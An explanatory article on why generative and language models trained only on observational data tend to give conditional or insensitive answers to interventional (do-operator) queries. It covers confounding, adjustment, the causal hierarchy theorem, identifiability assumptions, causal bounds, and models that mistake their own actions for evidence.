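# Why generative models trained on observational data can fail on interventional queries

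## Observing a value, setting a value, and two common wrong answers

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Language models and image generators are the best known, but a simpler one might learn from a hospital's patient records and produce plausible records of patients who never existed. Generative models normally learn the observational distribution, which is the distribution of the variables when nobody interferes with the system.

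A doctor who asks how many patients would recover if all of them received a drug is asking about an interventional distribution, the one that results when somebody sets a variable from outside. This can differ greatly from the observational distribution that the patient records come from, so a model that fits the records perfectly can still give the doctor a wrong answer.

Density estimation by maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a generative model, picks the parameter values that make the recorded data most probable. For a coin that landed heads seven times in ten, it gives 0.7 as the probability of heads. With plenty of data, a flexible model scores best when it matches the observational distribution, and the score does not take interventions into account. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, distinguish standard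 generative methods, which model the joint density of the variables, from causal ones, which aim at the distributions that interventions produce. Megiddo (2023) argues in *On the Use of Generative Models in Observational Causal Analysis* that an estimate of the joint distribution helps to predict some variables from others but does not suffice for causal conclusions, because a real intervention amounts to collecting data from a different distribution.

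### What it means to set a variable

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and random noise. For a lamp, the equation might be that it shines if the switch is on and the bulb works. The do-operator, written do(X=x), describes an intervention on such a model. As Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) explain in *External Validity*, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

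*Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) describes conditioning on X=x as taking the subset of the data where X happens to equal x. This leaves every equation unchanged. For example, most days with a low barometer reading are wet, but setting the reading low by pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

*From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) gives a numerical example. The variable z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, x is set to 5z, and y is set to x + 5z. Among samples where x is 1, the average of y is 2, because z must be 0.2 and 5z therefore adds 1 to x. If x is instead forced to be 1 regardless of z, the average of z is still 0, so the average of y is 1.

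In that system, z is a confounder, a common cause of the variable we set and the outcome. Confounders regularly lead to mistaken findings. Lopez-Paz recalls a paper in *Nature* which claimed that sleeping with the light on makes children short-sighted. But short-sighted parents tend to leave the light on, and their children tend to inherit the short sight.

A descendant of a variable is anything that the variable affects, directly or through other variables. Turning on a garden sprinkler wets the grass, and wet grass is slippery, so the wetness and the slipperiness are both descendants of the sprinkler. The season is not a descendant, because the sprinkler does not affect it. Intervening on a variable cannot change its non-descendants, however strongly they are correlated with it in the records.

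The propensity of a treatment or action is its probability in the recorded data, given the circumstances. The propensity of braking is close to 1 when the traffic light is red and low when it is green. Overlap means that every treatment of interest has a propensity above zero in all relevant circumstances. It fails for groups of very ill patients whom doctors never leave untreated, an example mentioned in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* (Didelez, 2025). No record exists of what happens to these patients without treatment. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) points out that recording more variables makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but makes overlap harder to satisfy.

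### Severity, treatment and recovery

Take an illness that is severe (Z=1) in half of the patients and mild (Z=0) in the other half. Doctors give a treatment (X=1) to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Mild cases recover (Y=1) with probability 0.8 untreated and 0.9 treated, severe cases with probability 0.3 untreated and 0.4 treated. So the treatment adds 0.10 to anybody's chance of recovery. For 1,000 patients the expected records look like this:

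| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |
| Mild, treated | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Severe, untreated | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Severe, treated | 450 | 180 | 0.4 |

Of the 500 treated patients, 225 recovered, and of the 500 untreated patients, 375. The same figures follow from the probabilities. Nine in ten treated patients are severe cases and nine in ten untreated patients are mild ones, so

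P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75

The treatment appears to do substantial harm, since the probability of recovery is 0.30 lower among patients who received it. These conditional probabilities are correct, and a perfect density estimator would return exactly the same numbers. An insurer who knows only that a patient received the treatment would be right to use them to guess whether that patient recovered.

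For the doctor's question, do(X=1) deletes the rule by which doctors choose whom to treat. Everybody gets the treatment, and half of everybody is severely ill, as before:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The difference is +0.10, which is what the treatment really does. Both calculations average the same recovery rates and differ only in the weights. Conditioning weights each level of severity by P(Z=z | X=x), its share among patients who received treatment x. The interventional calculation uses P(Z=z), its share among all patients. In general form this is the adjustment formula:

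P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

Epidemiologists call this formula standardization. It is useful because its right-hand side contains only quantities that an analyst can estimate from ordinary records. It is valid when Z accounts for all the confounding, Z is not a descendant of X, and overlap holds.

We can also get the same number by weighting each treated patient by the inverse of the propensity of treatment. The 180 recoveries among treated severe cases then count 1/0.9 each, which makes 200, and the 45 among treated mild cases count 1/0.1 each, which makes 450. The total is 650 in 1,000, or 0.65. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, prove that the two calculations always agree under overlap. The weights also show how fragile the result can be, since more than two thirds of it depends on the 50 mild cases that doctors treated against their usual habit. If they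 had never treated a mild case, there would be no data for estimating P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=0), and a model could only extrapolate.

Reversals like this one occur in real data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes the standard case, which compares two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a small puncture for 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because 77% of patients with large stones got surgery, against 24% of those with small stones. When Lopez-Paz applies the adjustment formula to the same table, surgery comes out ahead, with about 83% against 78% for the puncture.

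That result assumes that stone size is the only confounder, which we cannot confirm from the table. Hernán and Robins give a similar caution about their example of twenty heart patients, in which transplants seem to raise the risk of death by a factor of 1.26. Adjusting for severity brings the factor to exactly 1, meaning no effect. But if the records came from an observational study, they would be equally consistent with a helpful or a harmful transplant, because some unrecorded risk factor might be more common in one group than in the other.

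### The conditional answer and the insensitive answer

A generative model can get the doctor's question wrong in two largely unrelated ways. It gives the conditional answer if it returns P(Y | X=x) when asked for P(Y | do(X=x)). It gives the insensitive answer if it returns nearly the same distribution for every intervention. In the example, the natural insensitive answer is 0.60, the recovery rate over all patients.

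| | Treat everybody | Treat nobody | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Conditional answer | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Insensitive answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Which answer is worse depends on how they are scored. The insensitive answer is off by only 0.05 for each intervention and the conditional answer by 0.20, so a benchmark that measures average error would rank the insensitive model far ahead. Yet that model is useless for deciding whether to treat, and the conditional model would lead the doctor to withhold a treatment that works.

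*DoTime* (2026), a generator of synthetic time series for testing causal predictions, gives a clear example of the conditional answer. The paper compares pairs of networks of identical capacity, one trained with interventional data as context and the other with observational data only. The interventional network's predictions shift towards the true interventional distribution, while the observational network's predictions stay on the observational one. In the setting with a recorded confounder, the observational network got the direction of the effect right 63% of the time and the interventional network 78%. Root mean squared error, the usual measure, was similar for both, so the fault showed up in the sign of the effect. Training and test data came from the same generator, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other systems.

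The two wrong answers have different causes. The conditional answer uses the wrong weights. A model may have learned every recovery rate in the table and still average them over the patients who happened to get the treatment. More records of the same kind will not help, because they only make the estimates of 0.45 and 0.75 more precise. Correcting the error requires adjustment or data from real interventions.

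The insensitive answer arises when the model has learned little or nothing about the effect of X, perhaps because interventions were too rare or too noisy in training to be worth fitting. Adjustment cannot fix this. Suppose a model has learned that mild cases recover with probability 0.81 and severe ones with probability 0.39, which are the right averages for each group, but ignores treatment. The adjustment formula then gives 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.60 for either treatment. This model needs a stronger training signal about X. Making the conditional model more responsive to X would not help, because it already overstates the size of the effect threefold and gets the sign wrong.

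Returning the same distribution for every intervention is an error only when the outcome is a descendant of the variable being set. The proportion of patients who are severely ill is 0.5 under both do(X=1) and do(X=0), because treatment cannot change how ill people were when they arrived. Using the conditional probability given X=1, which is 0.9, would wrongly imply that treating everyone raises the proportion of severe cases from 0.5 to 0.9.

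### The phrase "observational bias"

"Observational bias" is a fair description of both errors, since in each the model stays close to what the records show, but it is not an established technical term for them. The established term for the problem behind the conditional answer is confounding bias, which does not cover the insensitive answer. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) uses this term for generative models.

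"Observational bias" has other meanings in other fields. Astronomers use it for the limits on what a survey can detect. *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars* (2026), for example, maps how much more easily the TESS space telescope finds large planets on short orbits than small or distant ones. The phrase can also refer to the habit of searching only where looking is easy. In physics-informed machine learning, which builds physical knowledge into models, an observational bias is desirable. It means conveying the physics through the training data instead of through the model's architecture or training objective, as *Pure and physics-guided deep learning approaches for spatio-temporal groundwater level prediction* (2026) explains. Observer bias is a separate concept, which Mahtani, Spencer and colleagues (2018) define in *Catalogue of bias* as a systematic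 departure from the truth in observing and recording information.

### Three data settings

Which of the two errors to expect depends largely on the model's training data. Often the data are purely observational, such as a hospital archive, a log of ordinary driving, or a collection of text. Such data do not in general determine the interventional distribution, as *ACTIVA* (2025) notes, so further assumptions are needed. With suitable assumptions, a generative model can target that distribution from the start. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) defines the target as the distribution of outcomes when the treatment is fixed and the distribution of the other recorded variables stays as it was. This is the adjustment formula again, except that the outcome may now be a whole image. Without such a correction, we should expect the model to give the conditional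 answer.

In other cases a large observational dataset comes with a few interventions, such as the hospital archive plus one small randomised trial. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2020), a method for choosing which interventions to try next, keeps the two kinds of data in separate datasets. Simply pooling them loses most of the trial's information. Adding a trial of 1,000 patients, half of them treated, to 100,000 records from the example moves the recovery rate among the treated from 0.45 to about 0.452, whereas the trial alone would have given about 0.65. Rare interventions also contribute little to the training loss, so a model can fit them poorly with almost no increase in that loss.

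Finally, some datasets have many interventions but few samples of each. The typical case is a genetic screen, in which a laboratory switches off thousands of genes, one at a time, and measures a modest number of cells for each. Confounding is less of a worry here because the experimenters set the values themselves, but the small samples make estimates noisy. A recovery rate estimated from 25 patients has a standard error of about 0.10, as large as the treatment effect in the example. With that much noise, a model that returns the overall average for every intervention may score about as well as one that predicts a different result for each, so the insensitive answer becomes the main risk.

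## Why a perfect fit to observational data leaves interventional answers open

An analyst who had recorded severity could correct the conditional answer in the earlier example. A more basic limitation of observational data is that different causal systems can produce exactly the same observational distribution and still respond differently to an intervention. Models of such systems are observationally equivalent, and a generative model that fits their shared distribution perfectly contains no information that distinguishes them.

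### Two systems with one distribution

The simplest example has two variables. *ACTIVA*, which presents a network that predicts the results of interventions from observational data, uses the pair below. N(m, v) is independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean m and variance v.

Model A: X = N(0, 1), Y = 0.8X + N(0, 0.36)

Model B: Y = N(0, 1), X = 0.8Y + N(0, 0.36)

In model A, where X causes Y, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In model B, where Y causes X, the same calculation with X and Y swapped gives X a variance of 1 and the same covariance. Means, variances and covariance completely determine a two-variable Gaussian distribution, so the models have the same joint distribution. For example, at X=1 and Y=0, model A gives a density of 0.242 (for X) × 0.273 (for Y given X) = 0.066, and model B gives 0.399 (for Y) × 0.166 (for X given Y)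 = 0.066.

If an intervention sets X to 5, the equation for Y in model A still holds, so Y has a mean of 0.8 × 5 = 4 and a variance of 0.36 from the noise. In model B, the intervention deletes the equation for X, and the equation for Y does not include X, so Y keeps its mean of 0 and its variance of 1.

| | Y given X=5 | Y under do(X=5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (X causes Y) | mean 4, variance 0.36 | mean 4, variance 0.36 |
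| Model B (Y causes X) | mean 4, variance 0.36 | mean 0, variance 1 |

The conditional answer is therefore correct if the world works like model A and wrong if it works like model B. The reverse is true of the insensitive answer, which leaves Y as it was.

Maximum likelihood cannot distinguish between the two models. The likelihood of a dataset is the product of the densities of its samples, and every possible sample has the same density under both models, so their likelihoods are equal on every dataset. An analyst who initially thinks model A is three times as probable as model B should still think so after a billion samples. More data only improve the estimate of the correlation, which is the same in both models. More parameters do not help either, because this distribution needs just a slope and two variances, and extra capacity only adds causal models that fit equally well.

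In practice, a model's interventional answer can depend on something as arbitrary as column order. Suppose two networks fit the data perfectly, and both generate a table one column at a time, with each column conditioned on the ones before it, but in different orders. We intervene by overwriting X with 5 as soon as the network generates it. If X comes first, the network then draws Y from its conditional distribution given X = 5, which has a mean of 4. If Y comes first, the network has already drawn Y when we overwrite X, so the mean of Y is still 0.

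Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives a short proof of the general point. A procedure that depends only on the observational distribution gets the same input from both systems, so it would have to return two different answers to that input to be right about both. Thomas uses this against a strict reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that the internal representations of large models converge on a shared model of reality as models and data grow. Even if they do converge, two networks could agree completely about the distribution above without determining what do(X=5) does.

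### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that a perfect fit to observational data usually leaves interventional answers open. They sort causal information into three layers: the observational distribution (Layer 1), all interventional distributions (Layer 2), and counterfactuals (Layer 3), such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it.

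A higher layer collapses to a lower one for a given system if every causal model that matches the system on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. If Layer 2 collapsed to Layer 1, a perfect fit to observational data would determine the result of every intervention.

The causal hierarchy theorem is that the structural causal models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. "Measure" here means Lebesgue measure, the ordinary notion of volume, on a suitable encoding of the models that treats two models as one if they agree on all three layers. The recorded variables must be finite in number, with finitely many values each, and there must be no causal loops. Hidden common causes may exist. (Gaussian variables have infinitely many values, so the pair above illustrates the theorem without strictly falling under it.)

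The informal claim that the layers "almost always" stay distinct means that, for a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of a collapse is 0. Exceptions can still exist despite having probability 0. For example, if a coin toss determines X and Y copies X, experiments on that system would settle every counterfactual.

But the exceptions concern only the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues also show that the observational distribution (Layer 1) never determines the answers to all interventional queries (Layer 2), because every structural causal model has an alternative with the same observational distribution but a different result for some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends this to systems with infinitely many variables.

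If some recorded variable affects another, we can easily construct a rival system in which a single hidden variable determines all the recorded ones at once. For the 1,000 patients of the severity example, one hidden draw would pick each patient's complete record: "mild, untreated, recovered" with probability 0.36, "severe, treated, recovered" with probability 0.18, and so on. The frequencies are the same as before, but overwriting the treatment no longer affects recovery, which stays at 0.60. This is a far-fetched account of a hospital, but it fits the records exactly as well as the system in which the treatment adds 0.10 to the recovery rate.

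Even if no variable in the true system affects any other, a rival system can produce the same observational data while containing an effect that never appears in them. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. In the true system, the first coin decides whether a patient is treated and the second whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival system, patients are treated when the coins match, and they recover when the first coin shows 1. A treated patient also recovers if the first coin shows 0 and the second shows 1, but without intervention this rule never applies, because patients whose coins differ are not treated. Both systems produce each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery with probability 1/4. But if everybody is treated, the extra rule applies to a quarter of the patients, and recovery in the rival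 system rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

The theorem concerns a whole layer, so a particular intervention may still be predictable. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading it as a general impossibility result.

### What a network can represent and what training can determine

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that the theorem holds even for neural networks large enough to approximate practically any function. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables may share a random number, which allows for hidden common causes. Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three layers.

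So the correct parameters exist, but the training loss on observational data measures only agreement on Layer 1, and other parameters with the same loss give different answers about interventions. Xia and colleagues extend the hierarchy theorem to this setting. They show that for all true systems except a set of measure zero, some neural causal model reproduces the observational distribution perfectly and still gets the higher layers wrong. The theorem places no limit on network size, and a bigger network can represent more causal systems, including more of the wrong ones.

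Eslami (2026) argues in *Interventional Score Geometry for Causal Inference* that diffusion models, which many image generators use, have the same limit. Instead of learning a density directly, these models learn its score, which is the gradient of the log-density (the direction in which it rises fastest, and how steeply). They turn random noise into samples by repeatedly moving it along the score. Because the score is a function of the density, observationally equivalent causal models have identical scores.

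In the Gaussian pair, the Y component of the score is (0.8X − Y)/0.36, whichever model is true. If we hold X at 5, it becomes (4 − Y)/0.36, which is the score of a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 0.36. A diffusion model that generates Y from this score returns the conditional answer, but if model B is true, the correct score under the intervention is −Y.

Eslami adds that knowing which variables we can manipulate does not help, because the part of the score that points along those variables is also the same for both models. Samples from real interventions would help, since a diffusion model could learn a separate score for each intervention. Diffusion neither causes nor removes the limit, which comes from the training data.

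### A lower bound for every observational learner

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, bound the error that no observational learner can avoid. Their assumptions favor the learner. All variables are binary, and each is a fixed function of its direct causes, combined with a noise bit that can flip the result. The learner knows the direct causes of every variable and how the noise enters, and the samples are independent. It only has to learn which value each variable takes for each combination of its causes. The bound covers the models with zero training error. In the noise-free case, these are the models that give the correct value for every combination in the data, whatever values they give for the others.

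Suppose a lamp depends on one or both of two switches, and the right switch automatically copies the left one. In the records, the switches and the lamp are either all on or all off. The lamp might follow the left switch, follow the right switch, need both on, or need at least one on. All four models have zero training error, however long the records get.

Suppose both switches and the lamp start on. One intervention turns off only the right switch, and the other turns off the left switch while holding the right one on. If the lamp follows the left switch, it stays on under the first intervention and goes out under the second. If it follows the right switch, the results are reversed. Any prediction for either intervention is wrong in one of the two models, so in at least one model the learner gets at least half of the interventions wrong.

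The general bound has the same form:

worst-case expected error ≥ ½ × (largest disagreement between two models with zero training error)

Error here means the share of interventions, up to a chosen cost, for which the prediction is wrong. The worst case is over all models with zero training error, since any of them might be the true one. The inequality holds for every learner, including randomised ones, because no prediction can be close to two models that are far from each other. The lower bound on error stays above zero even with unlimited data whenever two models with zero training error differ on a combination that ordinary operation never produces and some allowed intervention reveals the difference.

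This is a worst-case result, so a learner that guesses the simplest function may do much better in a world where simple functions are common. The bound falls to zero if ordinary operation eventually produces every combination of causes. We also cannot transfer the numbers to language models or image generators, which are neither binary nor noise-free. But in the switch example, unlike the Gaussian pair, the learner knows all the direct causes and still cannot answer, because overlap fails completely.

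Khanzadeh and colleagues also demonstrated this problem with images. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on similar held-out images. When the experimenters edited individual digits, however, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because colour and shape agreed in those images too. They propose running real interventions for which the remaining models give different predictions. For the lamp, the two interventions above are enough to identify one of the four models.

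### Assumptions that restore an answer

Analysts get causal answers from observational data by ruling out some of the equivalent models on grounds other than fit. The most common tool is a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to each variable it directly affects. In the Gaussian pair, if we know the arrow runs from X to Y, only model A remains, and the mean of 4 is correct.

With more variables, the graph provides a way to split the joint distribution into one factor per variable, namely its distribution given its direct causes. If there are no hidden common causes, observational data determine all of these factors. An intervention on X deletes the factor for X and leaves the rest alone:

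P(other variables | do(X=x)) = product of P(V | direct causes of V) over every variable V except X, with X fixed at x

For severity Z, treatment X and recovery Y, this product is P(Z=z) × P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z), and summing over severity gives the adjustment formula. Xia and colleagues prove the corresponding result for neural causal models. If the graph is known, there are no hidden common causes and every combination of values has positive probability, a neural causal model that follows the graph and fits the observational distribution also gives the correct distribution under every intervention. To intervene on X, we only need to replace its network with a constant.

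Hidden common causes make some queries unanswerable, but often leave others answerable. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, completely characterise which causal queries we can compute from a given graph. Xia and colleagues developed a way to test this with neural networks. They train two networks that both follow the graph and fit the data, one minimising the queried probability and the other maximising it. If the two probabilities are equal, the query has a single answer. The test is always right when optimisation is perfect, but in practice it has to treat a small enough gap as zero.

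Some assumptions about noise reveal the direction of an effect without a graph. One is that the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. In the Gaussian pair, subtracting 0.8X from Y leaves a remainder that is independent of X, and subtracting 0.8Y from X leaves one that is independent of Y, so the two directions look alike. Other kinds of noise break this symmetry. Suppose X still causes Y, but X is now +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise in Y is +0.6 or −0.6. The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.8:

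| X | Noise | Y = 0.8X + noise | X − 0.8Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.6 | 1.4 | −0.12 |
| +1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| −1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.12 |

When Y is predicted from X, the residual Y − 0.8X is the noise, which is +0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability whatever X is. When X is predicted from Y, the residual X − 0.8Y is smaller in magnitude when Y is larger in magnitude. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, so no linear model in which Y causes X, with independent noise, can produce these data. Ibeling and Icard cite the general result, from Shimizu and colleagues in 2006, that observational data determine the whole model if it is linear, the noise is non-Gaussian and there is no hidden confounding. The asymmetry fades as the noise gets closer to Gaussian, so detecting it takes more data.

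Another such assumption is that all the noise terms have the same variance, which is enough to identify the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. *ACTIVA* credits this result to Peters and Bühlmann (2014). The effect varies with the cause as well as with its own noise, so if the noise variances are equal, the variable with the smaller variance must be the cause. In Eslami's version of the Gaussian pair, X has variance 1 and Y has variance 1.64. If X causes Y, both noise terms have variance 1. If Y causes X, they have variances 1.64 and about 0.61. Assuming equal noise variances therefore singles out the model in which X causes Y.

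In *ACTIVA*'s pair, the noise variances are 1 and 0.36 in both causal directions, so assuming equal noise variances would wrongly exclude both models. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the units of measurement. Dividing Eslami's Y by its standard deviation of 1.28 gives both variables variance 1, and the noise variances are then unequal in both directions. Equal noise variances are plausible mainly when the variables share a natural unit and have similar sources of error.

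Observational data can never confirm an assumption of this kind, because the assumption excludes models that fit the data equally well. Ibeling and Icard prove a related result for counterfactuals, that no assumption strong enough to settle all of them can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments. Data can sometimes refute an assumption, though. For example, if linear regressions of two variables on each other both leave residuals that depend on the predictor, then the variables do not follow a linear model without hidden confounding.

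### Queries on which the models agree, and bounds where they do not

A query can have a definite answer even when the causal model is unknown. As *ACTIVA* points out, the equivalent models only need to agree on that query. Imagine a boiler with a whistle that responds only to pressure. Temperature and pressure are correlated, and we don't know which one drives the other, but we know there are no hidden common causes. Either way, pressure acts on the whistle directly and nothing confounds the two. So the records determine how setting the pressure would affect the whistle, but not how it would affect the temperature.

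Where the models disagree, it may still be possible to calculate a range. In *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026) define the identified set of a causal quantity as all the values it takes in models that have the assumed graph and reproduce the observational distribution. The ends of this set are the sharp bounds, and the uncertainty they describe would remain even with infinite data.

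If we allow for any amount of hidden confounding, the data on the same 1,000 patients give only a range for the treatment effect. Of these patients, 500 received the treatment, and 225 of those recovered. If everybody had received it, those 225 would still have recovered, but we don't know how many of the other 500 would have. The recovery rate under do(X=1) could therefore be anything from 0.225 to 0.725. The same reasoning puts the rate under do(X=0) between 0.375 and 0.875. The treatment effect must lie between 0.225 − 0.875 = −0.65 and 0.725 − 0.375 = +0.35.

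The observational data rule out very large effects but do not determine the sign. Without further assumptions, the range of average effects consistent with the data always has a width of 1 and includes zero when the treatment and outcome are yes-or-no variables. Recording severity does not narrow this range, because the bounds for mild and severe cases average out to the same range.

Assumptions weaker than no hidden confounding can still narrow the range of possible answers. One common assumption is that the data include an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment, such as a randomly assigned invitation to take a drug. Balke and Pearl derived sharp bounds for this case in 1997. Exact methods exist for many other graphs with discrete variables, but Zhu and colleagues note that the calculations can grow rapidly with the number of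 variables and categories.

Their own method uses neural networks to search for the extreme models. It trains the networks to fit the data while a penalty pushes the effect up or down, then extrapolates to the point where the penalty vanishes and the fit is exact. On benchmark problems with known bounds, its estimates were consistently closer than those of earlier general-purpose neural methods. But a search that misses the most extreme models will return too narrow a range, so we should trust approximate bounds less than exact ones.

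For outcomes without a natural minimum and maximum, there may be no useful bounds. Suppose a hidden variable C with mean 0 and variance 1 determines X, so that X = C, and Y = bX + (0.8 − b)C + N(0, 0.36). Without intervention, this reduces to Y = 0.8X + N(0, 0.36), which gives the familiar joint distribution for every value of b. Under do(X=5), the mean of Y is 5b, and b could be any real number.

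## How sequence and language models condition where they should intervene

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one item at a time, predicting each item from the ones before it. Most language models work this way, with words or parts of words as the items. The model is trained to match the probability of the next item given the earlier ones in the recorded sequences. If we then put a value of our own choosing into the context, the model treats it as if it had occurred naturally.

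### Two mixtures over a hidden cause

Suppose we write the 1,000 hospital records from the severity example as short texts such as "treated, recovered", leaving out severity, and train an autoregressive model on them. Given the prompt "treated", a model that fits well assigns "recovered" a probability of 0.45, which is the conditional answer. If doctors treated everybody, the recovery rate would be 0.65.

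The network may contain nothing that corresponds to severity, but its output has to match a calculation that uses it. Before any word appears, the patient has a 0.5 probability of being severely ill. Doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, so the word "treated" is evidence of severe illness. Bayes' rule gives

P(severe | treated) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Averaging the recovery rates of treated patients with these revised weights gives 0.45. For any hidden cause θ of both x and y, the conditional and interventional answers are

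P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) P(θ)

The first mixture weights each possible value of θ by its posterior probability given x. The second uses the prior probability, because setting x gives no evidence about what came before it. The second mixture is the adjustment formula again, but θ is now missing from the data, so we can't calculate the mixture from these records alone.

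The two mixtures coincide if x carries no information about θ, as when a coin toss decides who gets treated. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) states this condition for language-model agents that use software tools. An agent's action counts as an intervention if the agent's control signal fixes it independently of the usual causes of the variable being set. An agent that restarts a server at random times meets the condition, but one that restarts it whenever the server is slow does not.

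The two answers also coincide if the context already determines θ. After "severe, treated", both are 0.4, because "treated" adds no information about severity. They coincide too if y does not depend on θ once x is fixed, since the weights then do not matter.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

The same error can occur when the model itself chooses the value. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "delusion" for cases where the model treats its own action as evidence about what an expert knew.

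In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. We train a model on records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not of what the expert was told. The model's predictions about the expert are correct. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, and once the expert opens one, it predicts the prize with certainty.

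Now we let the model choose by sampling from its own prediction of the expert's choice. Say it samples box 1. That choice enters the context just as an expert's choice would, and the model again predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been equally certain about box 2. But the model had no information about the boxes, so the correct probability is

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

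The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything that comes from outside as ordinary observations. After an action a and an outcome o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an informed expert would take this action. It is useful evidence only when an expert, not the model, chose the action. The second formula drops it, so the model learns only from the consequences of its actions.

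Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model that imitates this expert starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing, the probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's choice, the probability rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 0.33 despite the loss.

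Each method was run three times for twenty pulls, with arm 1 as the best. In two of the three conditioning runs, the model settled on a wrong arm, and in one of these it pulled arm 3 nineteen times. In all three intervening runs, the model tried several arms before pulling mostly arm 1. Six runs are only an illustration, but the reason the conditioning model gets stuck is clear from the arithmetic.

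Goal-conditioned planning, which conditions the model on a desired result and copies the action that then becomes likely, has a similar flaw. In the hospital records, 600 patients recovered, and 375 of them were untreated. A model conditioned on recovery would therefore treat only 37.5% of patients, fewer than the doctors did, even though the treatment helps everybody. Recovery in the records is evidence that a patient's illness was mild, but setting recovery as the goal does not change how ill a patient is.

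In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the language model's words are actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees, but the next time the customer asks, it says cheeseburgers again. The assistant is conditioning on its own earlier answer as if someone who knew the menu had written it. Something similar can happen in training if a model's text ends up on the web and then in later training data, where the model's errors look like evidence.

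To train a model to make the distinction, they propose two kinds of teaching signal. In factual teaching, used for observations, the model predicts the next observation and the loss depends on the one that occurred, as usual. In counterfactual teaching, used for actions, the model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action and continues from there. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. This teaching is counterfactual because the expert's action did not take place. The model's sampled actions carry no information about θ during training, so the network learns not to use them as evidence.

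Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. Once the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action does not help, because the hidden circumstances may have been different. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

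The delusions disappear if there is no hidden confounder and become negligible if the observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew. If a customer pastes the whole menu into the conversation, the assistant's own words can do little to distort its beliefs about what is on it. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions, normally uses the correct formula because it treats actions as choices rather than random events to explain. Today's assistants get some of their training this way, so they may be less prone to this error than a model that only imitates text.

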